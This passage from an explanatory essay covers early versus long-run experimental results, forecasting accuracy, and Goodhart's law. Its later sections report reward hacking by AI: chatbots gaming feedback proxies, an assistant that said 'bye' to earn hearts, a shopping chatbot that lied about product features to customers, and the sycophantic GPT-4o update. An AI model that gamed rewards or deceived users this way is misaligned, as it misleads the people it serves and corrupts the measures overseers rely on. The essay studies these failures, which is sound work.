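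The study's "long run" is only two months, and the first 14 days make up 22% of it. If one group happens to include more keen viewers, its figures will be higher at both two weeks and two months, even if the new algorithm does nothing. Sigerson and colleagues point out that early and late differences are strongly related even in fake experiments, which analysts create by shuffling users between groups at random. Some of the agreement between Netflix's early and late results may therefore come from chance differences between the groups.

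Two months also leaves little time for users to change their habits, and a monthly subscriber has only about two chances to cancel. The study is good evidence that two weeks of data can predict results at two months, but it didn't test whether they can predict results at two years. Longer tests are rare because they are expensive. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) used two long tests at WeChat Search, a Chinese search service. They were the only long tests of a single change that the service ran during the period studied, and one of them lasted seven weeks.

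### When the early sign was wrong

Some companies did wait longer, and a few found that the long-run effect was the opposite of the early one. Facebook's ranking formula included terms that pushed down clickbait and other low-quality posts. Facebook measured the long-run effect of these terms with a holdout, a randomly chosen group kept without a change. The holdout group saw posts ranked with fewer of the terms. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes this test and a similar one at YouTube. Sigerson and colleagues report another test, in which Facebook sent people only the notifications most relevant to them.

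| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes quality terms | Posts shown up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent falls | Time spent higher after one year |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher after three months |

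These accounts are weaker evidence than a published experiment. The first and third come second-hand from leaked documents and books, and Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for how far activity at Facebook eventually fell. But in all three accounts, lower quality increased use at first and reduced it later.

A fault at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, had much larger early effects. It gave users in one experiment very poor search results, and searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and the advertisements looked more useful beside bad results. The fault counted as a success under the goals Bing's executives were using, which were the company's share of searches and its revenue per search.

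Kohavi and colleagues argue that users would eventually have gone elsewhere, but they did not measure this. Sigerson and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which Bing deliberately made its results worse. Users worked harder to finish the same tasks, gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

Kohavi and colleagues found a better early measure by splitting the monthly number of searches into three parts:

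$$\text{searches} = \text{users} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{searches}}{\text{session}}.$$

Bad search results increase queries per session, because people have to keep trying. Satisfied people come back more often, which increases sessions per user, so Bing made that a key measure in its experiments. The right early metric can therefore prevent some reversals, but choosing it requires understanding why the wrong one is rising.

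### Users learn slowly about quality

A misleading headline attracts clicks immediately, but readers stop trusting the site only after several disappointments. Many changes have both an immediate effect and a slower one, as users learn what to expect. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how researchers at Google measured the slower effect separately. The researchers studied how users learn to ignore ads in general after seeing poor ones, and how good ads make users more willing to click.

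In a typical study, one group of users sees a changed set of advertisements for about three months, while another sees the usual ones. Both groups then see the same advertisements. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from chance or from what they learned earlier.

The researchers would learn nothing from the first comparison until the three months were over, so they added a second. Each day, they randomly chose some other users to see the changed advertisements for that day only, and compared them with the people who had seen the changed advertisements all along. Both groups saw the same kind of advertisements that day, so the researchers could measure users' learning as it happened. Across ten changes, users' willingness to click moved quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly along an exponential curve.

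A simple model based on such a curve shows how a sign can change. If a change brings an immediate gain $a$ and an eventual loss $b$ from learning, and half of the learning happens in time $h$, the effect at time $t$ is

$$e(t) = a - b\left(1 - 2^{-t/h}\right).$$

Suppose that extra advertisements raise revenue by 10% immediately, that users' growing indifference will eventually cost 15%, and that $h$ is one month. After half a month revenue is still up by 5.6%, so a two-week test would show a clear gain. But the gain disappears after about 1.6 months, and after three months revenue is down by 3.1%, on its way to a lasting loss of 5%.

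The effect changes sign in the long run only if the immediate and learned effects have opposite signs and the learned effect is larger. When a search engine improves its results in a way that people notice at once, both effects are positive and the benefit grows. This may be why reversals are rare overall but more common in a few areas. Besides changes to content quality, the workshop participants named games that push players to spend heavily and some pricing experiments.

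Because of what it learned, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

### Twenty-one months of advertisements on Pandora

Users of the music service Pandora took even longer to react. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analysed an experiment with almost 35 million listeners. Pandora randomly assigned them to hear different numbers of advertisements and kept those assignments for 21 months. The group with the most advertisements heard 84% more per hour than the group with the fewest.

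By the final month, each additional advertisement per hour had reduced listening by 2.1%. The effect was in the expected direction from the start, but it took 12 to 15 months to level off, and a one-month test would have found only about a third of it. A company that relied on such a test would know that advertisements drive listeners away but could still play far too many. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, in which listening again took over a year to stabilise but subscriptions took less than six months. The time needed to measure a long-run effect therefore depends on the outcome, even within a single experiment.

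Goli and colleagues also checked whether Pandora could have skipped the experiment and used its ordinary records. They applied several standard methods for estimating cause and effect to the records of the 18 million listeners whose advertisements the experiment had not changed. A simple comparison suggested that each extra advertisement per hour reduced listening by 3.5%. Adjusting for age, postcode and earlier behaviour raised the estimate to 6.3%. A third method, which relied on differences in advertisers' demand between cities and age groups, gave 11.5%, more than five times the experimental result.

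One likely cause of the errors is that advertisers limit how often one person hears the same advertisement. People who listen all day use up the supply and then hear fewer per hour, so in the records, hearing fewer advertisements appears to make people listen more.

Pandora's records wrongly suggested that more advertisements lead to fewer paid subscriptions. That result would have seemed plausible, since annoyed listeners might never form a habit. In the experiment, each extra advertisement per hour increased the share of listeners who subscribed by 0.14 percentage points, because some people paid to avoid the interruptions.

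This is another reason to be wary of taking a surrogate index's weights from ordinary records. The workshop participants preferred to learn the weights from past experiments, as Bibaut and colleagues do, but few companies have run enough long experiments. However, two organisations reported that indices based on ordinary records usually led them to the right launch decisions, even if the estimates were biased.

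### A favourable case

These companies have advantages that most people who judge long-horizon actions lack. Pandora had about 1.8 million people in each of its nine test groups, whereas McCord had 253 pairs of boys. A platform can assign users at random with a few lines of code, and it has thousands of similar tests to learn from. It can also reverse most mistakes, although not always quickly. Three months after another fault at Bing, the affected users had not fully returned to their old habits.

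The goal is also unusually easy to measure, since a company can count hours of listening or daily users automatically. It is harder to tell whether those hours are good for the listeners. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking seldom affect well-being or political polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect. The evidence that early results suffice is therefore mostly about what keeps people using a service rather than how the service affects them.

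Even for that narrower question, companies don't choose at random which tests to continue. Sigerson and colleagues say teams usually stop a test early if its effect is very large in either direction. They stop obviously bad changes especially quickly, so they know less about how harmful effects develop than about how beneficial ones do. Kohavi and colleagues recommend stopping bad tests early because they see little value in continuing one that is significantly negative after a couple of weeks. A company that follows their advice will rarely find a change that starts badly and turns out well, as YouTube's demotion of low-quality videos did. And no company would leave a fault like Bing's running for a year to see whether the extra revenue lasted.

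Reversals also make better stories, so people are more likely to publish them, which creates a bias in the other direction. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so the true rate of reversals on platforms is unknown. The participants did agree on where early results are least reliable. Lessons from one kind of test, such as notifications, may not apply to another, such as ranking, and a metric's early value may be a poor guide when a company launches a new product or radically changes an old one.

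## Can the outcome be forecast instead of awaited?

An overseer who lacks a platform's thousands of past tests can still ask people or AI systems to forecast the outcome. A surrogate index is also a forecast, but analysts calculate it from early measurements. People and AI systems can use anything they know, and can forecast before anyone acts. If the apple grower could get reliable forecasts of the fifth-year harvest with and without the fertiliser, the grower wouldn't need to wait. But it is hard to find out whose forecasts are reliable.

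### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters usually give probabilities, so a single outcome rarely proves them right or wrong. The most common measure of their accuracy is the Brier score,

$$(f-x)^2,$$

where $f$ is the forecast probability and $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an adviser gives a 90% chance that fed trees will bear more apples than unfed ones. If they do, the score is $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$. If they don't, it is $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. The rule also encourages honesty. If the adviser believes the true chance is $p$, the expected score, $p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2$, is lowest when $f = p$.

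It takes many scores to tell a good forecaster from a slightly worse one. Suppose a type of event happens 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first scores better by only 0.01 on average, but the gap on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. By the formula used for fund managers, an overseer would need about 660 independent questions to tell the two apart.

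The overseer could ask all 660 questions today, but if they concern events ten years away, the scores will not arrive for ten years. By then a human forecaster may have retired, and developers will have replaced an AI model many times. One recession or war could also decide many of the answers at once, so the questions would provide less evidence than 660 independent ones.

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that old forecasts are often too vague to score, and that agencies may stop collecting the data needed to score them. One clear forecast from 1980 was that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, which was only about 4% above the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. Population is relatively easy to forecast, however, because most of the people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980.

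### Nuclear weapons and national borders

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected long-range forecasts in 1988 and 1997, and could score the last of them in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Some participants were experts who had worked on the topic professionally, and the rest were well-educated generalists.

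The researchers compared these forecasts with two simple baselines. One always predicts no change. The other gives every case the same probability of change, equal to the actual frequency over the period, which nobody could have known in advance. The table shows average Brier scores.

| Topic | Years ahead | No change | True frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
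| | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the experts only matched the baselines at five years but clearly beat them at 10 and 25. On borders, both groups beat the baselines, but expertise made no difference.

This is good evidence that forecasting 25 years ahead is possible. But Tetlock and his colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up paper, attributes the high accuracy to a mix of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters. Only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The participants spent only about a minute on each country, though, so more careful forecasts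 might have been better.

A forecaster's record also depends on luck. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave an average chance of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, while the non-experts gave 18%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. If someone had, the non-experts would have scored better, even though both groups' reasoning would have been the same. We can't tell from one outcome whether the experts judged the risk better or were just lucky.

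### Does short-range skill carry over?

If accuracy on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones, an overseer could pick forecasters by their record on one-year questions and then trust them on ten-year ones. Tetlock's data are encouraging. The nuclear experts were already ahead at five years, and their lead grew with the horizon, according to the follow-up paper. The border experts had no lead at five years or later.

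Two topics provide little evidence, though, and only one event on the nuclear list, Pakistan's tests in 1998, happened within five years of a forecast. The same people answered the short and long questions about the same countries in one sitting, so their results can't show whether someone who is good at predicting next month's news is also good at predicting the next decade. Tetlock and colleagues raise the possibility that the forecasters who do best in calm periods are more exposed to rare shocks.

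An overseer can at least check immediately whether a set of forecasts is consistent. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in five years and the risk stays constant, its chance of happening within 25 years is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. Most participants raised their estimates too little as the period grew longer, and the nuclear experts' estimates came closest to the formula. Consistent forecasts can still be wrong, but someone who says 10% for five years and 15% for 25 should be able to explain why most of the risk falls in the first five years.

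### The world and the effect of one action

Tetlock's participants forecast what the world would be like. *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a Manifund funding proposal, calls these "state" forecasts and contrasts them with "impact" forecasts. Someone judging a plan needs an impact forecast, which predicts an action's treatment effect.

An action's impact can be easier to forecast than its outcome. An adviser may correctly predict how much feeding trees will change the harvest in five years but be wrong about the size of the harvest, because nobody can predict a frost that far ahead and a frost hits fed and unfed trees alike. But scoring impact forecasts reliably usually takes a randomised trial, so forecasters can build a track record only on the kinds of action that somebody has tested.

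A trial is still needed even if a forecaster predicts the harvest "if the grower fertilises the trees" and is scored only when the grower does. Growers may fertilise mainly the trees that are already doing badly. An accurate forecaster would then predict poor harvests for fertilised trees even if the fertiliser works.

A good past trial is only partly informative about an intervention's future effects. *Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions* (2024) argues that applying an estimate to a later time is harder than applying it to another population, because the conditions that strengthen or weaken the effect can keep changing after the data end. For example, the effect of Uganda's grants on earnings depended on what work people without grants could find nine years later.

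### Experts predicting the results of trials

Economists have started to ask for predictions before a trial's results are known. In an early study, Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academics to predict how 15 incentives would affect people's effort in a short online task. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones.

The Social Science Prediction Platform now collects such forecasts routinely. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed its first 100 projects, which had received 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of those projects. The average forecast predicted the actual effects quite well but tended to be too high. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's field didn't help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. Some people did well in study after study,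 so past accuracy helps predict future accuracy. An overseer could reasonably ask many people, average their answers and expect an effect somewhat smaller than that average.

Few of these exercises cover long-run effects. One exception concerns GoBifo, an aid programme in Sierra Leone that gave villages about $5,000 each and helped them choose and manage their own projects. The organisers randomly chose half of 236 communities to take part. Casey, Glennerster and colleagues (*Long-Run Effects of Aid*, 2023) returned 11 years after the launch and asked 126 experts to predict what they would find. The programme had raised an index of public facilities and economic activity by 0.20 standard deviations, about two thirds of the early effect, but an index of local institutions, such as trust and participation in decisions, by only 0.06.

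The experts disagreed widely, especially about institutions. Policymakers in Sierra Leone were consistently more optimistic than academics and overestimated the programme's effects. Even though the experts were well informed and the four-year results had been public since 2012, the forecast an official got would have depended heavily on whom they asked.

In a broader test, 511 people predicted the short-run and long-run results of seven trials that had followed participants for at least five years. Experienced forecasters and academics were more accurate than lay people. Seven trials are too few to show how quickly accuracy declines as the horizon lengthens.

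### AI forecasters and questions about the next few months

AI systems have improved very quickly at state forecasts. In September 2026, they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a regular contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus that is open to people and machines. No AI system had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). De Neufville, who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, now thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters, after arguing a year earlier that they couldn't compete (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

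Metaculus also compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap is not statistically significant ($p = 0.935$), although four of the professionals individually beat every bot.

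All of these questions have short horizons. The cup's autumn season runs from 28 August to 1 January, and Metaculus adds new questions each week. The spring comparison of bots and professionals used questions about events between January and May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter (*FutureEval Spring Results*). The contests therefore don't test whether the same systems can forecast five or ten years ahead. A model that first matched the professionals in 2026 can't have a ten-year record before 2036. The contests also mostly test state forecasts, so they provide little evidence about whether a bot can predict what one action will change.

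How the systems reach their answers is also disputed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several models had caught up with superforecasters, people who had excelled in earlier tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone. It adds that the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the dispute, but its point about prices matters for long-horizon actions. Copying the market is a sensible way to predict next month's interest rate, but no market sets a price on the effect of a feeding plan in its fifth year.

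### Language models and unpublished trials

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) is the best test of AI impact forecasts so far. Economists often publish a detailed plan before they run a trial. Vivalt gave language models these plans, asked them to predict the results, and compared their predictions with the results in papers that came out later. The full sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all of them reporting randomised trials.

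The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its forecasts differed from the reported effects by a median of 0.053 standard deviations and an average of 0.098. Always predicting the mean effect from the other papers gives a median error of 0.082 and an average error of 0.122. The model's mean squared error was 39% lower than that benchmark's. Its ranges tended to be wider for effects that were harder to predict, so an overseer could use their width to decide which plans most need a real trial.

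These forecasts are useful, but their errors are large compared with many of the effects in question. GoBifo's effect on institutions was 0.06, so an average error could easily make GoBifo look harmful. Tennessee's pre-kindergarten programme lowered sixth-grade mathematics scores by 0.18, and a forecast that was 0.098 too favourable would have hidden more than half of the harm.

A model may seem to forecast a result that was in its training data. To guard against this leakage, Vivalt tested each model only on questions whose results first became public after its training data ended, and gave it no web access. Vivalt also excluded experiments with any earlier public findings, prompted the models to flag results they remembered, and closely examined papers with many nearly exact predictions. The models flagged nothing in the final sample. If Vivalt's finding had depended on a few leaks, removing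 the best-predicted papers would also have revealed this. The average error came mostly from a few papers that the models predicted badly.

The precautions are sound, but they make it difficult to test long-run forecasts. Researchers who follow people for ten years usually publish early results, and Vivalt excludes an experiment once any of its findings are public. A new follow-up of Tennessee's pupils, for example, would not qualify. To test long-run forecasts, researchers would have to include such experiments, give the model the early results and ask it to predict only the later ones.

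A developer could also avoid some of the wait by training a model only on text written before, say, 2010. Researchers could then ask it about the ten-year effects of programmes that began that year and score its answers immediately. The developer would have to keep every later document out of the training data, including old web pages updated since then. The model would have less text to learn from than current models, so its score would be only a rough guide to how well a current model can forecast the 2030s.

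## What happens to an early measure when an agent is rewarded for it?

Forecasts and surrogate indices both rely on records of how things usually turn out. When an overseer rewards an AI agent for a high forecast or index, the agent may start to behave in ways those records don't cover.

When an agent is rewarded for an early measure, reinforcement learning adjusts the agent thousands of times, each time in whatever direction raises that measure. Medicine involves some selection too, since drug companies favour compounds that score well on surrogates, but a drug's chemistry stays the same throughout a trial. Encainide suppressed extra heartbeats because of its chemistry, and would have done so even if nobody had been counting them.

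Suppose the apple grower pays the gardener for leafy trees. The gardener may discover that stripping the blossom off a tree makes it grow more leaves, because it then has no fruit to feed. The trees would get excellent leaf scores but bear no apples. The grower would not have seen this in earlier fertiliser trials, because nobody in them had a reason to remove the blossom.

### Goodhart's law

This problem is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) traces the idea to a 1975 work by the economist Charles Goodhart. For a surrogate index, the law describes a failure of comparability, the assumption that the same early measurements predict the same outcome in new cases as in old ones. The assumption fails because the old link between surrogate and outcome came from behaviour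 that was not aimed at the surrogate.

Suppose a company rates software after one week but cares how well it works after five years. Ten units of effort on real work raise both the rating and the five-year outcome by 10. Ten units of effort on presentation, such as tidy summaries and impressive demonstrations, raise the rating by 20 and the outcome by 0. If $r$ is effort on real work and $p$ is effort on presentation, then

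$$\text{rating} = r + 2p, \qquad \text{outcome} = r.$$

Nobody in the company's old records put effort into presentation, so the rating always equalled the outcome. An index fitted to those records predicts one point of outcome for each point of rating. The company then rewards an agent for its rating.

| Real work | Presentation | Rating | Predicted outcome | True outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
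| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The agent gets the highest reward by doing no real work, which the index predicts will be twice as good as the work the company used to get. More records of the same kind would not help, because the index already fits the existing ones perfectly.

More varied records would help a little. Suppose past workers averaged five units of each kind of effort, and the two varied independently by the same amount. The rating would then correlate with the outcome at only 0.45, and a regression would predict an increase of 0.2 in the outcome for each extra point of rating. For a rating of 20, it would predict an outcome of 6, which is much closer than 20 to the true outcome of 0 but still too high.

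Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this idea into a definition. A proxy is a reward that correlates with the true goal under some ordinary way of behaving, which they call the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy does worse on the true goal than the base policy did. In the example, the base policy achieves 10 and the agent achieves 0. They found the same pattern in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood sugar control, and in the training of a language model. In the traffic simulation, higher average speeds went with shorter journeys when the cars drove much as people do, but this correlation no longer held once an algorithm controlled some cars to maximise average speed.

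Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent strays from the base policy. They prove that with a suitable penalty, a higher score guarantees some improvement on the true goal, and that a stronger correlation allows a smaller penalty. The method worked in all their test environments. But it keeps the agent close to familiar behaviour, whereas reward modelling was attractive because an agent could find solutions its user would never have thought of.

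### When more optimisation does harm

Rewarding an imperfect measure, or proxy, often works at first. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* describes experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed, while the proxy kept rising. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the usual explanation for language models. Early in training, responses that score well are better. With further training, the model starts to produce responses of a kind that was rare in the evaluator's own training data, and superficial features then dominate the score.

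A measure can fail in this way even without deliberate deception. An overseer who picks the highest-rated of many plans tends to pick one whose rating is too high. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises mathematical work by El-Mhamdi and others on how harmful this is. If extreme errors in the measure are much rarer than extreme differences in real quality, the top-rated plans are still good. As extreme errors become relatively more common, stricter selection stops helping and then makes the expected result worse. An early rating of a ten-year plan can be very wrong, so an overseer who picks the best-rated of a million plans may do worse than one who picks from ten.

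### Teachers who changed the answers

Test scores measure what pupils have learned reasonably well if nobody has tampered with the scores. In 1996, Chicago's public schools began to attach serious consequences to them. Schools in which fewer than 15% of pupils reached national norms in reading went on probation, and their staff could eventually be dismissed. Pupils in some grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up to the next grade.

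*Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) looked for cheating by teachers and administrators, such as altering pupils' answer sheets. It flagged classes whose scores jumped one year and stalled the next, and whose pupils gave improbable runs of identical answers. The paper estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. The new policies increased cheating in low-achieving classes but not in others. On any one subject test, about 1.1% of classes met the strictest definition of cheating, and each policy raised that share by roughly half a percentage point or more in classes well below average.

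In 2002 the school district let the researchers test their method by having more than 100 classes retake the exam a few weeks later, under conditions that made cheating impossible. The table shows the average gain in reading since the previous year, in the exam's standard points.

| Classes | Gain on the first test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| All classes in Chicago | 14.3 | not retested |
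| Suspicious answers, large gain | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers, ordinary gain | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |

The third row is the most worrying for an overseer, because someone looking only at the first test's scores would have had no reason to investigate. These classes scored slightly above average on that test, but their pupils had learned only about half as much as usual.

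The last row is more encouraging because many teachers had raised scores by teaching well, and their pupils kept the gains. So a measure can stay informative after it becomes a target, if cheating is risky and most people are unwilling to do it. That protection may be weaker for AI agents, because every copy of an agent will know a trick it learned in training, while one teacher's cheating affects one class.

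Jacob and Levitt also altered real answer sheets to test how much cheating their method would miss. It caught the change less than 60% of the time when they corrected six consecutive answers for half of a class, and only 4% of the time when they corrected three answers for a quarter of a class. Schools can also raise scores without falsifying answers. Jacob and Levitt cite evidence that schools served meals with more calories on test days and were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during testing.

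### Seven-day engagement and heart emojis

People can also make a measure unreliable without cheating or even realising it. At the workshop on online experiments, one participant gave an example of what Sigerson and colleagues call metric gaming. A company notices that, in past experiments, changes that raised users' engagement after seven days also raised it after 60. A team then tries to raise seven-day engagement by sending a notification every seven days. In the past experiments, people who came back after a week had probably found something they liked. Now many come back because of the notification, so their return is much weaker evidence that they will still be there after 60 days.

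Developers of chatbots face the same problem when they use people's reactions as rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes an experiment with Meta's AI assistant, whose users can respond to a message with a heart emoji. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week or two later. They trained a reward model to predict which messages would receive a heart. Across ten versions of the assistant that Meta had not trained to get hearts, the correlation between the predicted and actual rates was 0.95.

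They then trained new versions with the predicted hearts as part of the reward. In a live test, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts than the baseline, but its helpfulness score from a separate reward model fell by 16%. It also began to say goodbye for no reason. The share of responses containing the word "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the assistant said it at every turn. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one in the training data.

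The reward model correctly predicted that the new version would receive more hearts. But a heart no longer meant the same thing, because an assistant can earn one by ending a chat warmly without having been useful. The live test counted hearts, so it could not show whether the users who gave them were still more likely to return.

Another team at Meta had the opposite problem, as its reward model stopped predicting engagement even a week ahead. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in seven-day tests. The exception was version 12. On conversations from real users, the reward model rated its responses above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful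 versions. Yet the amount of use among people who used the characters fell by 2.9%.

There was a warning before release, when a second reward model, trained on conversations from inside the company, scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two models as a danger sign, and try to keep the win rate below 65%. This is a sensible use of a second measure. The weekly tests also revealed the mistake quickly, because the goal was a week's engagement. But a seven-day test can't show whether people are better off after a year of talking to AI characters, or whether they still want to talk to them.

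Some researchers want developers to reward longer-run measures instead. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes collecting people's preferences over longer periods and using signs of harm, such as a user's declining skills, as feedback in training. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a system that predicts several kinds of user behaviour over different periods, so that developers can see which one a model is exploiting and penalise it. Both ideas should make the reward harder to game, but an agent could still learn to hide the signs of declining skill without preventing the decline.

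### Asking the customer again after the purchase

People usually rate a chatbot at the end of a conversation, before they know whether its advice was any good, so they have to predict how things will turn out. The chatbot has just influenced that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens if people give the rating after the outcome instead.

They distinguish two values. The foresight value is how well users expect to do, given what they believe after the conversation:

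$$V_{\text{foresight}} = E_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[\,U(s,z)\,].$$

In this formula, $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ is the state of the world (such as whether a television really has a certain feature), $b$ is what the user believes about it, and $U$ is how well the user will do on average. The hindsight value replaces the user's beliefs with those of a separate model of the world, $P^W$:

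$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = E_{s \sim P^W}\,[\,U(s,z)\,].$$

In the second formula, the conversation still affects what the user buys, but it no longer affects what the television can do. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by lying about the television, but the same lie lowers the hindsight value if the user then buys the wrong one. The model of the world may be inaccurate, but the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the user about it.

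The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. The chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three options. The customer had one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could not see the features. A customer who bought nothing had a utility of 0, and one whose purchase failed the requirement had −1. Otherwise, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. If two televisions had 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one gave a utility of 1 and buying the other gave 0.77.

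A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and judged the conversations. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 of its comparisons to train each chatbot, a smaller model with seven or eight billion parameters. Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell. The table shows the final results in the shopping setting for the smaller chatbot, Llama-2-7B, trained with PPO, a common algorithm. Satisfaction ranges from −1 to 1.

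| Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

No purchase can score below −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. They would have done better to buy nothing, but their satisfaction was almost perfect. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The same happened with restaurants and courses.

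Simulated outcomes made the chatbot much more honest, even when the small chatbot's own model simulated them (a utility of 0.12). But a utility of 0.18 is only a modest improvement on buying nothing. One failure explains part of the difficulty. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot recommended one for $950 without mentioning that another had them for $770. The simulated customer learned that the racks were adjustable but not that a cheaper dishwasher also had them, and so had no reason to complain.

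Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online. Each made one imaginary purchase with pre-written answers from a chatbot trained in one of the two ways, this time based on Llama-3-8B. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the chatbot again and chose whether to return the item.

| | Immediate feedback | Simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
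| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of purchases regretted | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome. An overseer with only those ratings could not have known that one chatbot was misleading its customers.

The experiment is convincing about short-run feedback, but its task is very different from judging long-horizon actions. Its main results come from simulated users and from models that were small by 2025 standards. In a separate check, the simulated judge agreed with the majority of human participants in all ten scenarios, but with so few scenarios, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 26%. Most importantly, the outcome of each purchase was already in a table of features, so the simulator only had to look it up.

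The method's theoretical guarantee is also weaker over long periods. Liang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator sees the first $N$ steps after the conversation, the error in comparing two chatbots is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the best and worst possible results in one step, and $\gamma$ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If every month counts 1% less than the previous one, a year of hindsight leaves out 88% of the total weight. Reducing that to 10% would take 19 years of hindsight.

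A simulator could model those years, but its output would be a forecast of the plan's effects, with the errors such forecasts have. An agent trained on those forecasts might learn to propose plans that the simulator wrongly predicts will succeed. That could hardly happen in the shop, because the agent could not change which television had 8K resolution.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave hundreds of millions of people a chatbot with a similar fault when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

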